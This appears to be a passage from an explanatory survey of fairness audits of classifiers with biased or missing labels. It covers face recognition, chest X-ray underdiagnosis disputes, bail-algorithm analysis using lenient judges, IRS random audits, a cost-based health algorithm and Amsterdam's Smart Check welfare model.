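The laboratory's other criterion is whether a difference has practical consequences, which it assessed against a police guideline of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 people. At a threshold of 50, the expected false alert rate for Black women is about 1 in 370 with a watchlist of 18,000 faces and 1 in 3,700 with 1,800. The laboratory judged the system inequitable with the larger watchlist and equitable with the smaller one, although Black women's rate relative to other groups' would be the same with both.

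Essex Police paused its live face recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), a statement from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

### Who chooses the test data

All these audits depended on someone other than the program's maker choosing the faces or photos. A company that publishes its own test data as proof of fairness can leave out the cases that would count against it. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019) showed in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* that a deliberately chosen sample can make unfair decisions look fair and still resemble the full data so closely that an outsider would struggle to notice. They measured fairness by demographic parity, not error rates, but the same risk applies to any test set whose selection nobody else can check.

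Even if a company publishes its test data, an auditor therefore needs to draw the sample independently, ideally at random from the target population, or at least see the full records from which the company drew it. The British tests partly meet this standard, because the Metropolitan Police collected the photos in 2022 to evaluate a different company's program, and the laboratory ran the searches itself. But the police and the Home Office are the customers, and they also choose the threshold. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promised an independent watchdog for police use of the technology. Such a body could test programs on a random sample of the photos that officers submit, although someone would first have to identify the people in them.

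## Chest X-ray studies whose test labels may be biased

The auditors in the previous section knew the right answers, because they knew who was in each photo or had a biopsy of each lesion. A study of archived X-rays usually has only what a radiologist wrote at the time. If radiologists overlooked disease more often in some groups, the labels are wrong more often for those groups in both the training data and the test data. Since 2021, researchers have argued over whether such an archive can show that a classifier underdiagnoses any group.

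### Missed illness in 707,626 images

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on three public collections, separately and combined: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital (371,858 images), CheXpert from Stanford (223,648) and ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (112,120). They split the data at random, keeping all of a patient's images in the same part, and used the same threshold for all patients. The classifiers received only the images.

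"Positive" here means "no finding", the label for an X-ray with no recorded disease. A false positive is therefore an ill patient the classifier marks as healthy, and a false negative is a healthy patient it marks as ill.

In MIMIC-CXR, the only collection with data on race and insurance, the FPR was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients in two of these groups often had an even higher FPR. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher FPR than white women. Women and younger patients also had the highest FPRs in CheXpert and in the combined data. In the NIH collection, men and patients over 80 had the highest FPRs, but that collection has few patients over 80, and the hospital admits only people with illnesses its researchers are studying.

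The groups with a high FPR had a low FNR. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that if the classifier were merely noisier for these groups, both rates would be higher. Because only the FPR was higher, they conclude that the classifier selectively underdiagnoses these groups. They suspect that the classifier amplifies underdiagnosis by doctors, which may already be present in the labels.

The argument is good evidence against plain noise. But false positive and false negative rates also move in opposite directions whenever one group effectively has a different cutoff from another, which can happen even if every diagnosis is correct.

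### A test set with the doctors' mistakes in it

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, object mainly to splitting the data at random into training and test sets. If doctors underdiagnosed a group, the labels in both sets would share that bias. A classifier that copied the doctors would then show no gap in error rates between groups, while a correct classifier would show one because it disagreed with the test labels.

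They also argue that a measured gap is evidence of underdiagnosis only if the test labels are mostly right. In that case, the training labels, which come from the same pool, would be mostly right too, and the classifier would have had no biased labels to learn from.

We can test this with a small example. Suppose groups A and B each have 300 obviously ill patients, 100 mildly ill patients and 200 healthy ones. The classifier is always right about the obviously ill and wrongly marks 20 of the healthy as ill. In group A, doctors diagnose everyone correctly and the classifier marks the mildly ill as ill, so the FPR is 0% and the FNR is 10%. The table gives some possibilities for group B.

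| Mildly ill patients whom doctors label healthy | Classifier marks the mildly ill as | Measured FPR | Measured FNR | True FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | Healthy | 0% | 6.7% | 25% |
| All 100 | Ill | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 60 of 100 | Healthy | 11.8% | 7.7% | 25% |

The top row is Bernhardt and colleagues' copying classifier, which misses a quarter of the ill patients while its measured FPR matches group A's. The middle row is their correct classifier. When it detects illness that doctors overlooked, the result counts as a false alarm, so the underdiagnosed group has a higher FPR, whereas Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found a lower one. Neither case explains the reported pattern.

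In the bottom row, if the 100 mildly ill patients look alike and most have a "healthy" label, the classifier marks them all healthy. The test counts this as a miss for the 40 patients whom doctors diagnosed correctly, but as a success for the other 60, who were labeled healthy. The classifier therefore misses all 100 patients, while doctors missed 60, which is the amplification that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues describe. This is a way out of the dilemma, because labels can mislead the classifier and still be accurate enough to reveal part of the harm. The measured gap would then understate the true one.

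The result is different when illnesses are missed at random. In the bell-curve example where a random 40% of a group's ill patients were labeled "healthy", both measured error rates were higher for that group, so anyone applying the test for noise would have dismissed a real case of underdiagnosis.

X-ray classifiers can learn a bias that affects one group from mislabelled training data. Jones and colleagues labelled a random quarter of one group's ill patients as healthy in the training data of several medical image collections, then tested on the original labels. Accuracy fell more for that group where the images made group membership easier to detect, and it didn't fall significantly where the AUC for detecting the group was below 0.9. On chest X-rays, the AUC was above 0.9 for age, race and sex. The experiment doesn't show that doctors in Boston or Stanford introduced such a bias into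 their labels.

### One threshold and unequal shares of healthy patients

Bernhardt and colleagues also point out that the groups differ in how many patients are healthy, and that a single threshold should then produce unequal error rates. They give the share of women in CheXpert with the "no finding" label:

| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| Under 40 | 15% | 14% | 21% |

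Groups with different rates of disease would still have the same FPR and FNR if the classifier used only the signs of disease and applied a single threshold. But a classifier that can infer age and race from the image will also learn that young patients are more often healthy, and will label them healthy on weaker evidence.

In the bell-curve example, suppose healthy patients' scores centre on 1, ill patients' scores centre on −1, and every label is correct. Suppose also that the classifier reports "no finding" when it puts the chance of health above 30%. With the CheXpert shares, it would miss illness in 3.1% of ill white women over 40 and 10.8% of ill Black women under 40. It would raise false alarms for 44.8% of healthy women in the first group and 22.3% in the second. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported this pattern, which can therefore arise even when doctors make no labelling mistakes.

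Their results for race came from MIMIC-CXR, where the difference is smaller. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) list "no finding" for 29% of white patients' images and 38% of Black patients'. The same calculation gives FPRs of 15.3% for white patients and 20.6% for Black patients, and FNRs of 16.5% and 11.9%. Unequal shares could therefore produce a racial gap in the reported direction, but we can't use these invented curves to estimate how much of the actual gap the unequal shares explain.

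One of Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' own results fits this explanation. They also measured how often a patient is ill when the classifier reports "no finding". This rate was lower for women than for men and lower for younger patients than for older ones, the reverse of the pattern in FPR. In the CheXpert calculation, 43% of the older women classified as healthy are ill, compared with 34% of the younger women. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also attribute the reversal to unequal prevalence.

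The gap can still harm patients. If the labels are right, young patients who are ill really do go undiagnosed more often. The remedy depends on the cause. A developer can correct for differences in prevalence by reweighting the data or moving thresholds, but Bernhardt and colleagues think that systematic underdiagnosis may require new labels.

### Labels that software took from reports

Software labelled most of these images by searching the radiologists' reports for mentions of disease, and it makes mistakes. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report that found nothing "to suggest pneumonia", which the software labelled as pneumonia. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also counted uncertain mentions as negative, so they treated a report of possible pneumonia as no pneumonia.

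Bernhardt and colleagues cite a comparison with radiologists' annotations in which CheXpert's software-generated "no finding" label had an F1 score of 0.76. F1 combines the share of the software's "no finding" labels that are correct with the share of true "no finding" cases it identifies. If the two shares were equal, about a quarter of the labels would be wrong and the software would miss about a quarter of the true cases.

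It might seem that errors like these can't create a gap if the software is equally unreliable for everyone. They can when the groups have different shares of healthy patients. Suppose the software labels 24% of healthy patients as ill and 2.4% of ill patients as healthy, which gives an F1 of about 0.76 when 9% of patients are healthy. Now test a perfect classifier on these labels:

| Share of patients who are healthy | Measured FPR | Measured FNR |
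|---|---|---|
| 7% (as for white women over 40) | 1.8% | 29.6% |
| 21% (as for Black women under 40) | 6.1% | 10.6% |

Again the FPR is higher and the FNR lower in the younger group, although the classifier never misses an illness. The younger group has more healthy patients, so a larger share of those labelled ill are healthy people whom the software mislabelled.

The labelling software may also be less reliable for some groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that this was untested. In *No Fair Lunch* (2023), Jones, Castro and colleagues imagine software that reads English reports better than Spanish ones, so that patients in one region get worse labels. They also argue that different causes can produce identical patterns in a dataset. More images from the same archive wouldn't help distinguish those causes.

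### The second critique and the reply

*Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues, 2022) is another critique in the same issue of *Nature Medicine*. Its six authors all worked at the NIH Clinical Center, the source of one of the three collections. A confounder is a characteristic that differs between groups and also affects the errors. Age is an obvious candidate. Glocker and colleagues report that Black patients are on average five to eight years younger than other patients in CheXpert, and two to five years younger in MIMIC-CXR. Women account for 60% of Black patients' images in MIMIC-CXR, compared with 43% of white patients'. Since young patients and women had high FPRs, differences in age and sex may explain some of the racial gap.

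Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both critiques in the same journal. They had already addressed several of the points in their original paper. There they conceded that labels from clinical records are "not an unbiased ground truth". They argued that error rates should be equal even where prevalence isn't, because a patient wrongly sent home suffers the same harm whatever the cause. They also rejected separate thresholds as a general solution, because small groups have too few patients to set a threshold reliably, combining age, sex and race multiplies the number of thresholds, and racial categories have unclear boundaries.

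These are reasonable answers to the question of whether the gap matters, but they don't establish its cause, although the word "underdiagnosis" seems to imply that the cause is known.

Glocker and colleagues tried to separate the causes of the gaps by resampling the test images so that the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates. The gaps shrank but didn't disappear. The remaining gaps aren't necessarily due to wrong diagnoses, because differences in prevalence also affect what the classifier learns in training. A classifier that has learned to call young patients healthy too readily will still do so on a balanced test set. The type and size of abnormalities also differ between racial groups in the large X-ray archives, which contributes to the gaps. Resampling doesn't correct wrong labels, so they may contribute too.

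Newer studies often have the same limitation. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) balances its test sets but uses labels generated by software. *From Detection to Mitigation* (Mottez, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that retraining a classifier's final stage on selected cases narrowed the gaps by sex, age and race on both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. In the experiments with inserted bias, however, corrections that appeared to work when tested on corrupted labels sometimes performed badly on clean ones. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026), an audit of missed diagnoses of rare conditions, more cautiously treats its fairness claims as limited by each dataset's label definitions.

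### Fairness at a new hospital

Testing a classifier at another hospital avoids randomly splitting one hospital's data into training and test sets. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a Boston hospital, and tested them on five other collections. Models that were more accurate on the Boston data were also more accurate elsewhere, but the fairer models often didn't stay fairer. For five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic examined, models with smaller gaps between groups in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. For three more, the relationship was positive but weak.

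A "no finding" classifier trained on CheXpert had almost the same false positive rate for both sexes when tested on CheXpert, with a difference of 0.1 percentage points. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving women's rate 3.2 points higher than men's.

This is strong evidence that passing a fairness test at one hospital doesn't show that a classifier will be fair at another. It is weaker evidence about the original dispute, because the new gap could come from the classifier, or from the labels and patients in Boston, where "no finding" applied to 40% of images instead of 10%. Testing at a second hospital exposes mistakes peculiar to the first. But the test data still share a bias with the training data if doctors at both hospitals tend to overlook the same disease in women, or if the same software labelled both archives, as it did here.

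Yang and colleagues also found that models whose internal representations contained more information about a patient's age or race tended to have larger gaps between groups. On average, the models with the least of this information had smaller gaps at new hospitals than the models chosen for having the smallest gaps at the hospital where they were trained. Both the prevalence explanation and the copied-diagnosis explanation predict that group information matters, so this result isn't evidence for one over the other.

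### Radiologists read the images again

Better labels are available for a few collections. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model that learns from X-rays paired with written reports, without disease labels. They used 666 CheXpert test images that radiologists had relabelled, and compared the model with three other readings by radiologists. With disease as the positive outcome, CheXzero was about as accurate overall as the radiologists, but its gaps in FNR were larger for all three conditions in the main comparison, including fluid around the lungs. On MIMIC-CXR, where the labels came from software, it showed the familiar pattern of a higher "no finding" FPR and a lower FNR for women, younger patients and Black patients.

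The CheXpert result is the best evidence here that the gaps aren't just an artefact of software labels, but it has two weaknesses. First, if the 666 images have the same racial mix as the rest of CheXpert, only about 36 show Black patients, and fewer still show Black patients with any given condition. So few patients can't support the paper's P-values, which are as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶ and probably come from comparing 1,000 computer-generated resamples of the same images. Second, the human readers were judged against other radiologists. If radiologists tend to make the same mistakes, the readers' gap will look small, and a model that avoids those mistakes will be marked wrong.

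Learning without labels doesn't remove doctors' bias from the training data. CheXzero learned from radiologists' reports, so if the radiologists left a disease out, the model had nothing to learn it from.

It also matters whether the experts read the images or only the reports. Yang and colleagues used 39,053 images from PadChest, a Spanish collection, with labels assigned by physicians. Of 48 findings, 31 had a gap between the sexes of more than 5 points, and 45 had a gap of more than 20 points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. But PadChest's labels are based on the original reports. A physician who rereads a report can correct the software's reading of it, but can't tell whether the radiologist overlooked something in the image.

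Rafferty and Rajan had two radiologists review the existing labels for some MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images, and the radiologists often disagreed with the labels. Asking them whether they agreed with a label may have made them more likely to accept it. Having them read the images without seeing the labels would be a stricter test, and assessing fairness would require counting the disagreements separately for each group.

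### What would settle it

Even a blind second reading depends on the same X-ray and on a radiologist with similar training. To find out whether radiologists underdiagnose a group, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on the original diagnosis, such as a CT scan of the lungs or how the patient's illness later developed. *Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs*, a study that distinguishes two forms of heart failure, calls for future studies to take their labels from echocardiography (ultrasound of the heart).

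The patients who get the second test would have to be a random sample of everyone X-rayed, or verification bias would replace label bias.

With such a sample, an evaluator could first compare the archive's labels with the independent results. If ill Black women were labelled "no finding" more often than ill white men, either the doctors or the labelling software would have introduced the bias, and the evaluator could find out which by comparing the doctors' reports with the independent results. The evaluator could then use those results to measure the classifier's true FPR and FNR, and check whether separate thresholds for each group would make both rates equal across groups or whether the scores are worse for some groups.

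## Studies that recover outcomes the data left out

An evaluator who suspects that records are biased can look for outcomes that the biased process did not filter. Comparing the gap between groups in the ordinary records with the gap calculated using the recovered outcomes shows how far the records distorted the measurement. Researchers made the same comparison in the experiments with inserted bias, but they had altered the data themselves and still had the originals.

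### Approving a few people by lot

The most direct method is to accept a random sample of the people who would otherwise be refused. Suppose a lender approves 7,000 people who repay their loans and refuses 10,000 other applicants. It can't tell how many of the 10,000 would have repaid, so it lends to 200 of them chosen at random. If 60 repay, then about 30% of the refused applicants, or 3,000 people, would have repaid. The FNR of the lender's rule is therefore about 3,000 ÷ (7,000 + 3,000), or 30%. With only 200 extra loans, the 95% interval for the FNR runs from 25% to 34%. Repeating the calculation for each group gives an estimate of the true gap in FNR between groups.

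A lottery chose the 200, so it doesn't matter what loan officers noticed about applicants but didn't record. Kallus and Zhou's reweighting and the correction for partial checking can both fail if those unrecorded observations predict the outcome. But the lottery leaves the lender with 140 bad loans.

Valdrighi and colleagues add exploration to a lending algorithm, so that it tends to approve a wider range of applicants and can better predict the outcomes missing from its data. In partly simulated tests, it was nearly as fair as an algorithm given everyone's true outcome.

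### Judges who release more defendants than others

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) uses bail hearings in New York City, where a rota assigns the judges and some judges release far more people than others. This serves as a substitute for releasing defendants at random, which a court could hardly do when a judge wants to detain them. The data cover 595,186 cases and 268 judges between 2008 and 2013.

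"Positive" here means that a defendant would commit misconduct if released, by missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. Judges released 73% of defendants, and nobody knows what the others would have done. Arnold and colleagues trained an algorithm on the released defendants, without using race, and had it recommend release for the 73% of all defendants with the lowest predicted risk. A false negative is a defendant the algorithm recommends releasing who would commit misconduct, and a false positive is one it would detain who would not.

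They estimated the missing outcomes separately for white and Black defendants, as follows. The numbers in the third step are imaginary.

1. For each judge, calculate the share of defendants released and the share of those released who committed misconduct.
2. Compare judges who worked in the same court at similar times. The rota gives them similar defendants, so differences in misconduct should come from whom they chose to release.
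3. Draw a line through the results. If misconduct is 26% for judges who release 70% of defendants, 29% for those who release 80% and 32% for those who release 90%, the line reaches 35% at a release rate of 100%. A judge who released everyone would have filtered out nobody, so 35% is the estimated misconduct rate for all defendants.
4. Do the same for the share of released defendants who both committed misconduct and had a release recommendation from the algorithm.

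This gives two quantities for each race, and dividing the second by the first gives the FNR.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct and have a release recommendation | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| FNR | 22.6/34.6 = 65% | 21.3/43.6 = 49% |

Among defendants who would reoffend or abscond, the algorithm thus recommends releasing 65% of white defendants and 49% of Black defendants. The FPR, calculated from the same quantities and the algorithm's overall release rate for each race, is about 15% for white defendants and 17% for Black defendants.

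Arnold and colleagues combine the two gaps into one measure:

disparity = (FPR gap × share who would not commit misconduct) + (FNR gap × share who would)

The FNR and FPR gaps both count as positive when they favour white defendants. On average, the algorithm recommends release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same outcome. Most of this disparity comes from the FNR gap. The FPR gap was not statistically significant, so an evaluator who compared only how often the algorithm detained harmless people in each group could have missed the disparity.

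Even accurate scores can produce this pattern when misconduct is more common in one group, as in the earlier example with a single threshold of 0.50. Arnold and colleagues still count the pattern as discrimination, because people with the same outcome get different recommendations.

### How much depends on the line

No judge released everyone, so the estimates depend on how the line is extended past the most lenient judges. The appendix to the bail paper gives results for a straight line, a quadratic curve and a "local" line that gives more weight to judges with high release rates. The figures above use the local line. The error rates in this table are calculated from the appendix's estimates.

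| Line | FPR: white, Black | FNR: white, Black | Combined disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 13%, 20% | 61%, 51% | 8.6 points |
| Quadratic | 16%, 14% | 67%, 41% | 8.0 points |
| Local | 15%, 17% | 65%, 49% | 7.9 points |

The combined disparity hardly changes, but the gap in false negative rates ranges from about 11 to 27 points, and the gap in false positive rates changes direction. The study is therefore much stronger evidence of an overall disparity than of how that disparity divides between false positives and false negatives.

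### Why selection mattered so little

When Arnold and colleagues used only the released defendants, they measured a disparity of about 6.7 points instead of 7.9. The 1.2-point difference was borderline statistically significant. An evaluator who ignored the detained defendants would have reached nearly the same conclusion, so selective labels in test data sometimes do little harm.

In theory, the effect could be much larger. Suppose the FNRs of 65% for white defendants and 49% for Black defendants are the true ones. Suppose also that, among defendants who would commit misconduct, judges release 80% of those whom the algorithm would release and 50% of those whom it would detain. The FNR among released defendants is then 75% for white defendants and 61% for Black defendants. These figures are about 10 and 12 points too high, but the gap between the groups shrinks only from 16 points to 14.

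If judges were stricter with Black defendants and released only 20% of those whom the algorithm would detain, the measured FNR for Black defendants would rise to 79% and the gap would change direction. As with Kallus and Zhou's residual unfairness, the effect on the gap depends on whether selection moves the error rates by different amounts in the two groups.

New York's judges probably came closer to the first case. They released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. They also decided without this algorithm, so the evaluation avoided the automatic gap of zero that comes from testing a classifier only on people it accepted. The stop-and-frisk records were more selective than the bail records because they covered only people officers had chosen to stop.

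The way the combined measure weights the two gaps may also explain the 1.2 points. About 30% of released defendants committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 39% of all defendants, so the FNR gap gets less weight among the released. Even if selection left both gaps unchanged, this difference in weight would lower the disparity by about 1.2 points. Selection may also have changed the two gaps in opposite directions, which a combined measure can hide.

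The finding comes from one city and a hypothetical algorithm, so it doesn't justify ignoring selection elsewhere. A lender that refuses most applicants from one group and few from another would have much more reason to worry about selection.

### Correcting the training data as well

The bail algorithm learned only from released defendants, and this selection could also have made the algorithm itself less fair. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull tested this in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024; published in a journal in 2025), using a slightly smaller sample and a simpler model that adds up points for 12 characteristics, such as age, current charges and past convictions.

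Fitting such a model requires only certain averages, not each person's outcome. One such average is the share of defendants who have a past felony conviction and would commit misconduct. The lenient-judge method can estimate these averages for all defendants, including those whom judges detained.

Trained the usual way, the model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points higher than those of white defendants with the same outcome. Here, too, correcting for selection improved accuracy but left the disparity almost unchanged, at 2.7 points. The model's squared error, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for misconduct, 0 otherwise), fell by about 12.5%.

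Arnold and colleagues removed the disparity by adjusting the inputs. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a past felony conviction than white defendants with the same outcome, so the researchers subtracted that difference from the input for Black defendants. They did the same for the other characteristics and refitted the model. The new model had no disparity in average scores, and its squared error was 12.1% lower than the original model's. Removing the disparity therefore gave up only a small part of the accuracy gained by correcting for selection.

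Adjusting the inputs using data from only the released defendants left a disparity of 0.2 points. A developer without quasi-randomly assigned judges could therefore have removed most of the disparity, but could not have gained the same accuracy.

The squared errors in these results rely on the same extrapolation as the corrections, because nobody observed the detained defendants' outcomes. Equal average scores don't guarantee equal error rates at a particular threshold, although the adjusted model's recommendations had relatively low disparity. The adjustment also uses race explicitly, so its legal standing in the United States is unclear.

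### Random tax audits

Tax authorities face a similar problem, because they learn whether a return is correct only if they audit it. But the IRS, the US tax agency, also audits a random sample of returns almost line by line. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, compared 71,878 of these random audits with 780,627 ordinary ones. Here, "positive" means the taxpayer underreported the tax owed.

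The IRS doesn't record race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their name and neighbourhood. They calculated a lower and an upper estimate of the disparity in audit rates, and used voter records from North Carolina, which include race, to check that the true disparity should lie between the two. By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

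Most of the disparity came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers with low or moderate incomes. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. To find out whether differences in underreporting explained this, Elzayn and colleagues calculated, for each group and each level of underreporting,

audit rate at that level = share of audited claimants at that level × group's audit rate ÷ share of all claimants at that level

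Suppose the IRS audits 3% of the claimants in a group, 20% of those audited underreported by a certain amount, and 10% of all claimants in the group underreported by that amount. The IRS then audits 6% (20% × 3% ÷ 10%) of the claimants who underreported by that amount. Ordinary audits provide the 3% and 20% figures, but the 10% figure has to come from random audits.

Black claimants had a higher audit rate at every level of underreporting, including among people who had underreported by less than a dollar. They therefore had a higher FPR and a lower FNR, although the IRS audits so few people that it misses nearly all underreporting in both groups.

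### What the tax agency was looking for

Elzayn and colleagues then used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing the same number of claimants to audit. Two of the methods used perfect information about each return, and two used predictions of what an audit would find.

| How claimants are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
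| Most underreported tax, perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Most underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest credit overclaims, perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest credit overclaims, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The direction of the disparity depends on what the model is built to detect. The largest amounts of underreported tax tend to come from business income, and the claimants who owe them are disproportionately not Black. Large credit overclaims usually involve a child the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim. These errors appeared on 27% of Black claimants' returns, compared with 16% of other claimants' returns. The rules may contribute, because an unmarried person can't claim a partner's child even when helping to support that child.

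The IRS's main programme for auditing these claimants looks for overclaimed credits, and its results closely resemble the last row of the table. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that this choice of target is an important cause of the disparity, and collecting more records for Black taxpayers wouldn't remove that cause.

Prediction errors seem to add to the disparity. The difference in audit rates would be 1.08 points if overclaims were known perfectly, but it is 1.75 points when they are predicted. One possible reason is that the birth records used to check claims more often lack the father's name for children claimed by Black taxpayers. The evidence for this is only suggestive because the IRS keeps the details of its model confidential.

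Looking for all underreported tax would find more money, but each audit would cost more. The IRS spends an average of about $370 to audit a claimant with substantial business income and $23 to audit any other claimant.

### Judging a health algorithm by illness instead of cost

A dataset can include everyone and still record the wrong outcome. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examine a widely used commercial algorithm that identifies patients for extra care. Like the hospital in Akpinar and colleagues' example, the algorithm used healthcare costs as a stand-in for needs.

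Black and white patients with the same risk score had similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker. This is because the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same level of need. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that this bias cut the number of Black patients the algorithm identified for extra care by more than half.

The choice of outcome affects error rates. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black patients are seriously ill, and 60 of the white patients but only 40 of the Black patients have costs high enough to qualify for extra care. An algorithm that predicts costs perfectly selects those 100 patients. It makes no errors about costs, but if the outcome is illness, its false negative rate is 40% for white patients and 60% for Black patients. A random sample of cost records, however large, would not reveal the problem.

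The new measure has to be better than the old one. If a study measured illness from medical records, for example, it would understate the needs of a group whose illnesses doctors diagnose less often. Illness also isn't the same as benefit, and teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2025) note that programmes like this one assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

### What each method assumes and costs

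| Method | Main assumptions | Main costs and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Random approvals or audits | The follow-up reveals the true outcome, and the sample has enough people from each group | Bad loans, or audits of honest taxpayers |
| Comparing lenient and strict judges | Judges get similar defendants, affect misconduct only through release, and the line holds up to a release rate of 100% | Little new data collection, but many judges and cases |
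| A better outcome measure | The new measure is closer to what matters and doesn't share the old one's bias | Someone has to collect or link the data, and anyone missing from the records stays missing |

Arnold and colleagues could partly check the first assumption about judges, and found that lenient and strict judges saw defendants with similar ages, charges and criminal records. The second assumption is harder to test. It would fail if, for example, some judges were better than others at persuading the people they released to return to court. The method doesn't require strict and lenient judges to agree about who is risky, which makes it more credible than methods that do.

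Using lenient judges or a lottery to recover missing outcomes doesn't correct a biased label. In the bail data, misconduct includes new arrests, which raises the same doubt as the arrest records used to judge COMPAS. Missed court dates don't depend on arrests in this way, but when Arnold and colleagues predicted only those, the conventional model's risk scores were still 1.1 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same outcome. The disparity was 2.4 points for arrests alone, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the outcomes aren't equally common.

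Random tax audits come closest to solving both problems, because the tax authority picks returns at random and an examiner investigates each one instead of relying on an existing label. These audits can still miss some underreporting, and they are expensive. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) cite an average cost of $6,418 for a face-to-face audit and $564 for one by post. At the face-to-face rate, 71,878 audits would cost about $460 million. Elzayn and colleagues could use the results because the IRS already ran the programme to estimate how accurate tax returns are.

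## Amsterdam's welfare model, from test data to live use

In 2019, the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a classifier for welfare applications. It trained the model on investigations that its own staff had chosen to carry out, whereas the American tax agency's random audits covered honest and dishonest taxpayers alike. The city tested the model for bias and corrected some of what it found. When it tried the corrected model on live applications, the gaps between groups reversed. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the statistics, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the background.

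"Positive" here means that an application is what the city calls "investigation worthy". A false positive is an applicant whom the model flags although nothing in the application needs investigating. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, so a false positive can distress applicants and delay a payment they need.

### What the model learned from

The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had picked these cases because something looked wrong, and more than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. The data had selective labels because nobody had investigated the other applicants. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation, so the data may also have had label bias.

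Smart Check used 15 features, including a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that could stand in for them. Staff could see how each feature affected the score, and the model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

That threshold is less strict than it looks because of the training data. Suppose 7% of applications merit investigation, half the training records are positive, and the investigated cases are otherwise typical. Oversampling the positives then makes the model's odds about 13 times too high, so an applicant who scores 0.56 has about a 9% chance of needing investigation.

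### The first model's error rates

Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| FPR | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| FNR | 56% | 41% |
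| Share who are positive | 47% | 60% |

The city had three datasets: the past investigations (split into training and test parts), a "pre-pilot" set of more recent applications, and the live pilot. Lighthouse doesn't say in its methodology which one produced this table. The high shares of positives point to the past investigations. But by the measure in the second row, non-Dutch applicants are 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged, which is close to the 30% that Lighthouse reports for the pre-pilot.

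### The measure the city chose

The city judged fairness by the second row, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The FPR divides the same number by the negatives only, so

wrongly flagged share = FPR × share of the group who are negative

The city's measure is the false positive rate (FPR) multiplied by the share of applicants in the group who are negative. For Dutch applicants it is 25.9% × 53%, or 13.7%. For non-Dutch applicants it is 43.9% × 40%, or 17.7%. The FPR is 1.7 times as high for non-Dutch applicants, but the city's measure is only 1.3 times as high, because a smaller share of them are negative.

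An applicant whose papers are in order would care more about the FPR, the chance that someone like them is investigated. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group in these data, it would have passed the city's test, even though its FPR would have been 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch ones. The two measures are closer when positives are rare, because nearly everyone is then negative.

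The city also considered the measure in the third row, on which Dutch applicants do worse, but rejected it as too focused on efficiency. When the groups differ in their share of positives, a model could still have the same FPR for both and be wrong about the same share of its flags in each, but it would have to miss a larger share of the positives in the group that has more of them. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it calls a trade-off between these measures mathematically guaranteed in that case. A more accurate model could also narrow several gaps at once.

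### Reweighting and its apparent success

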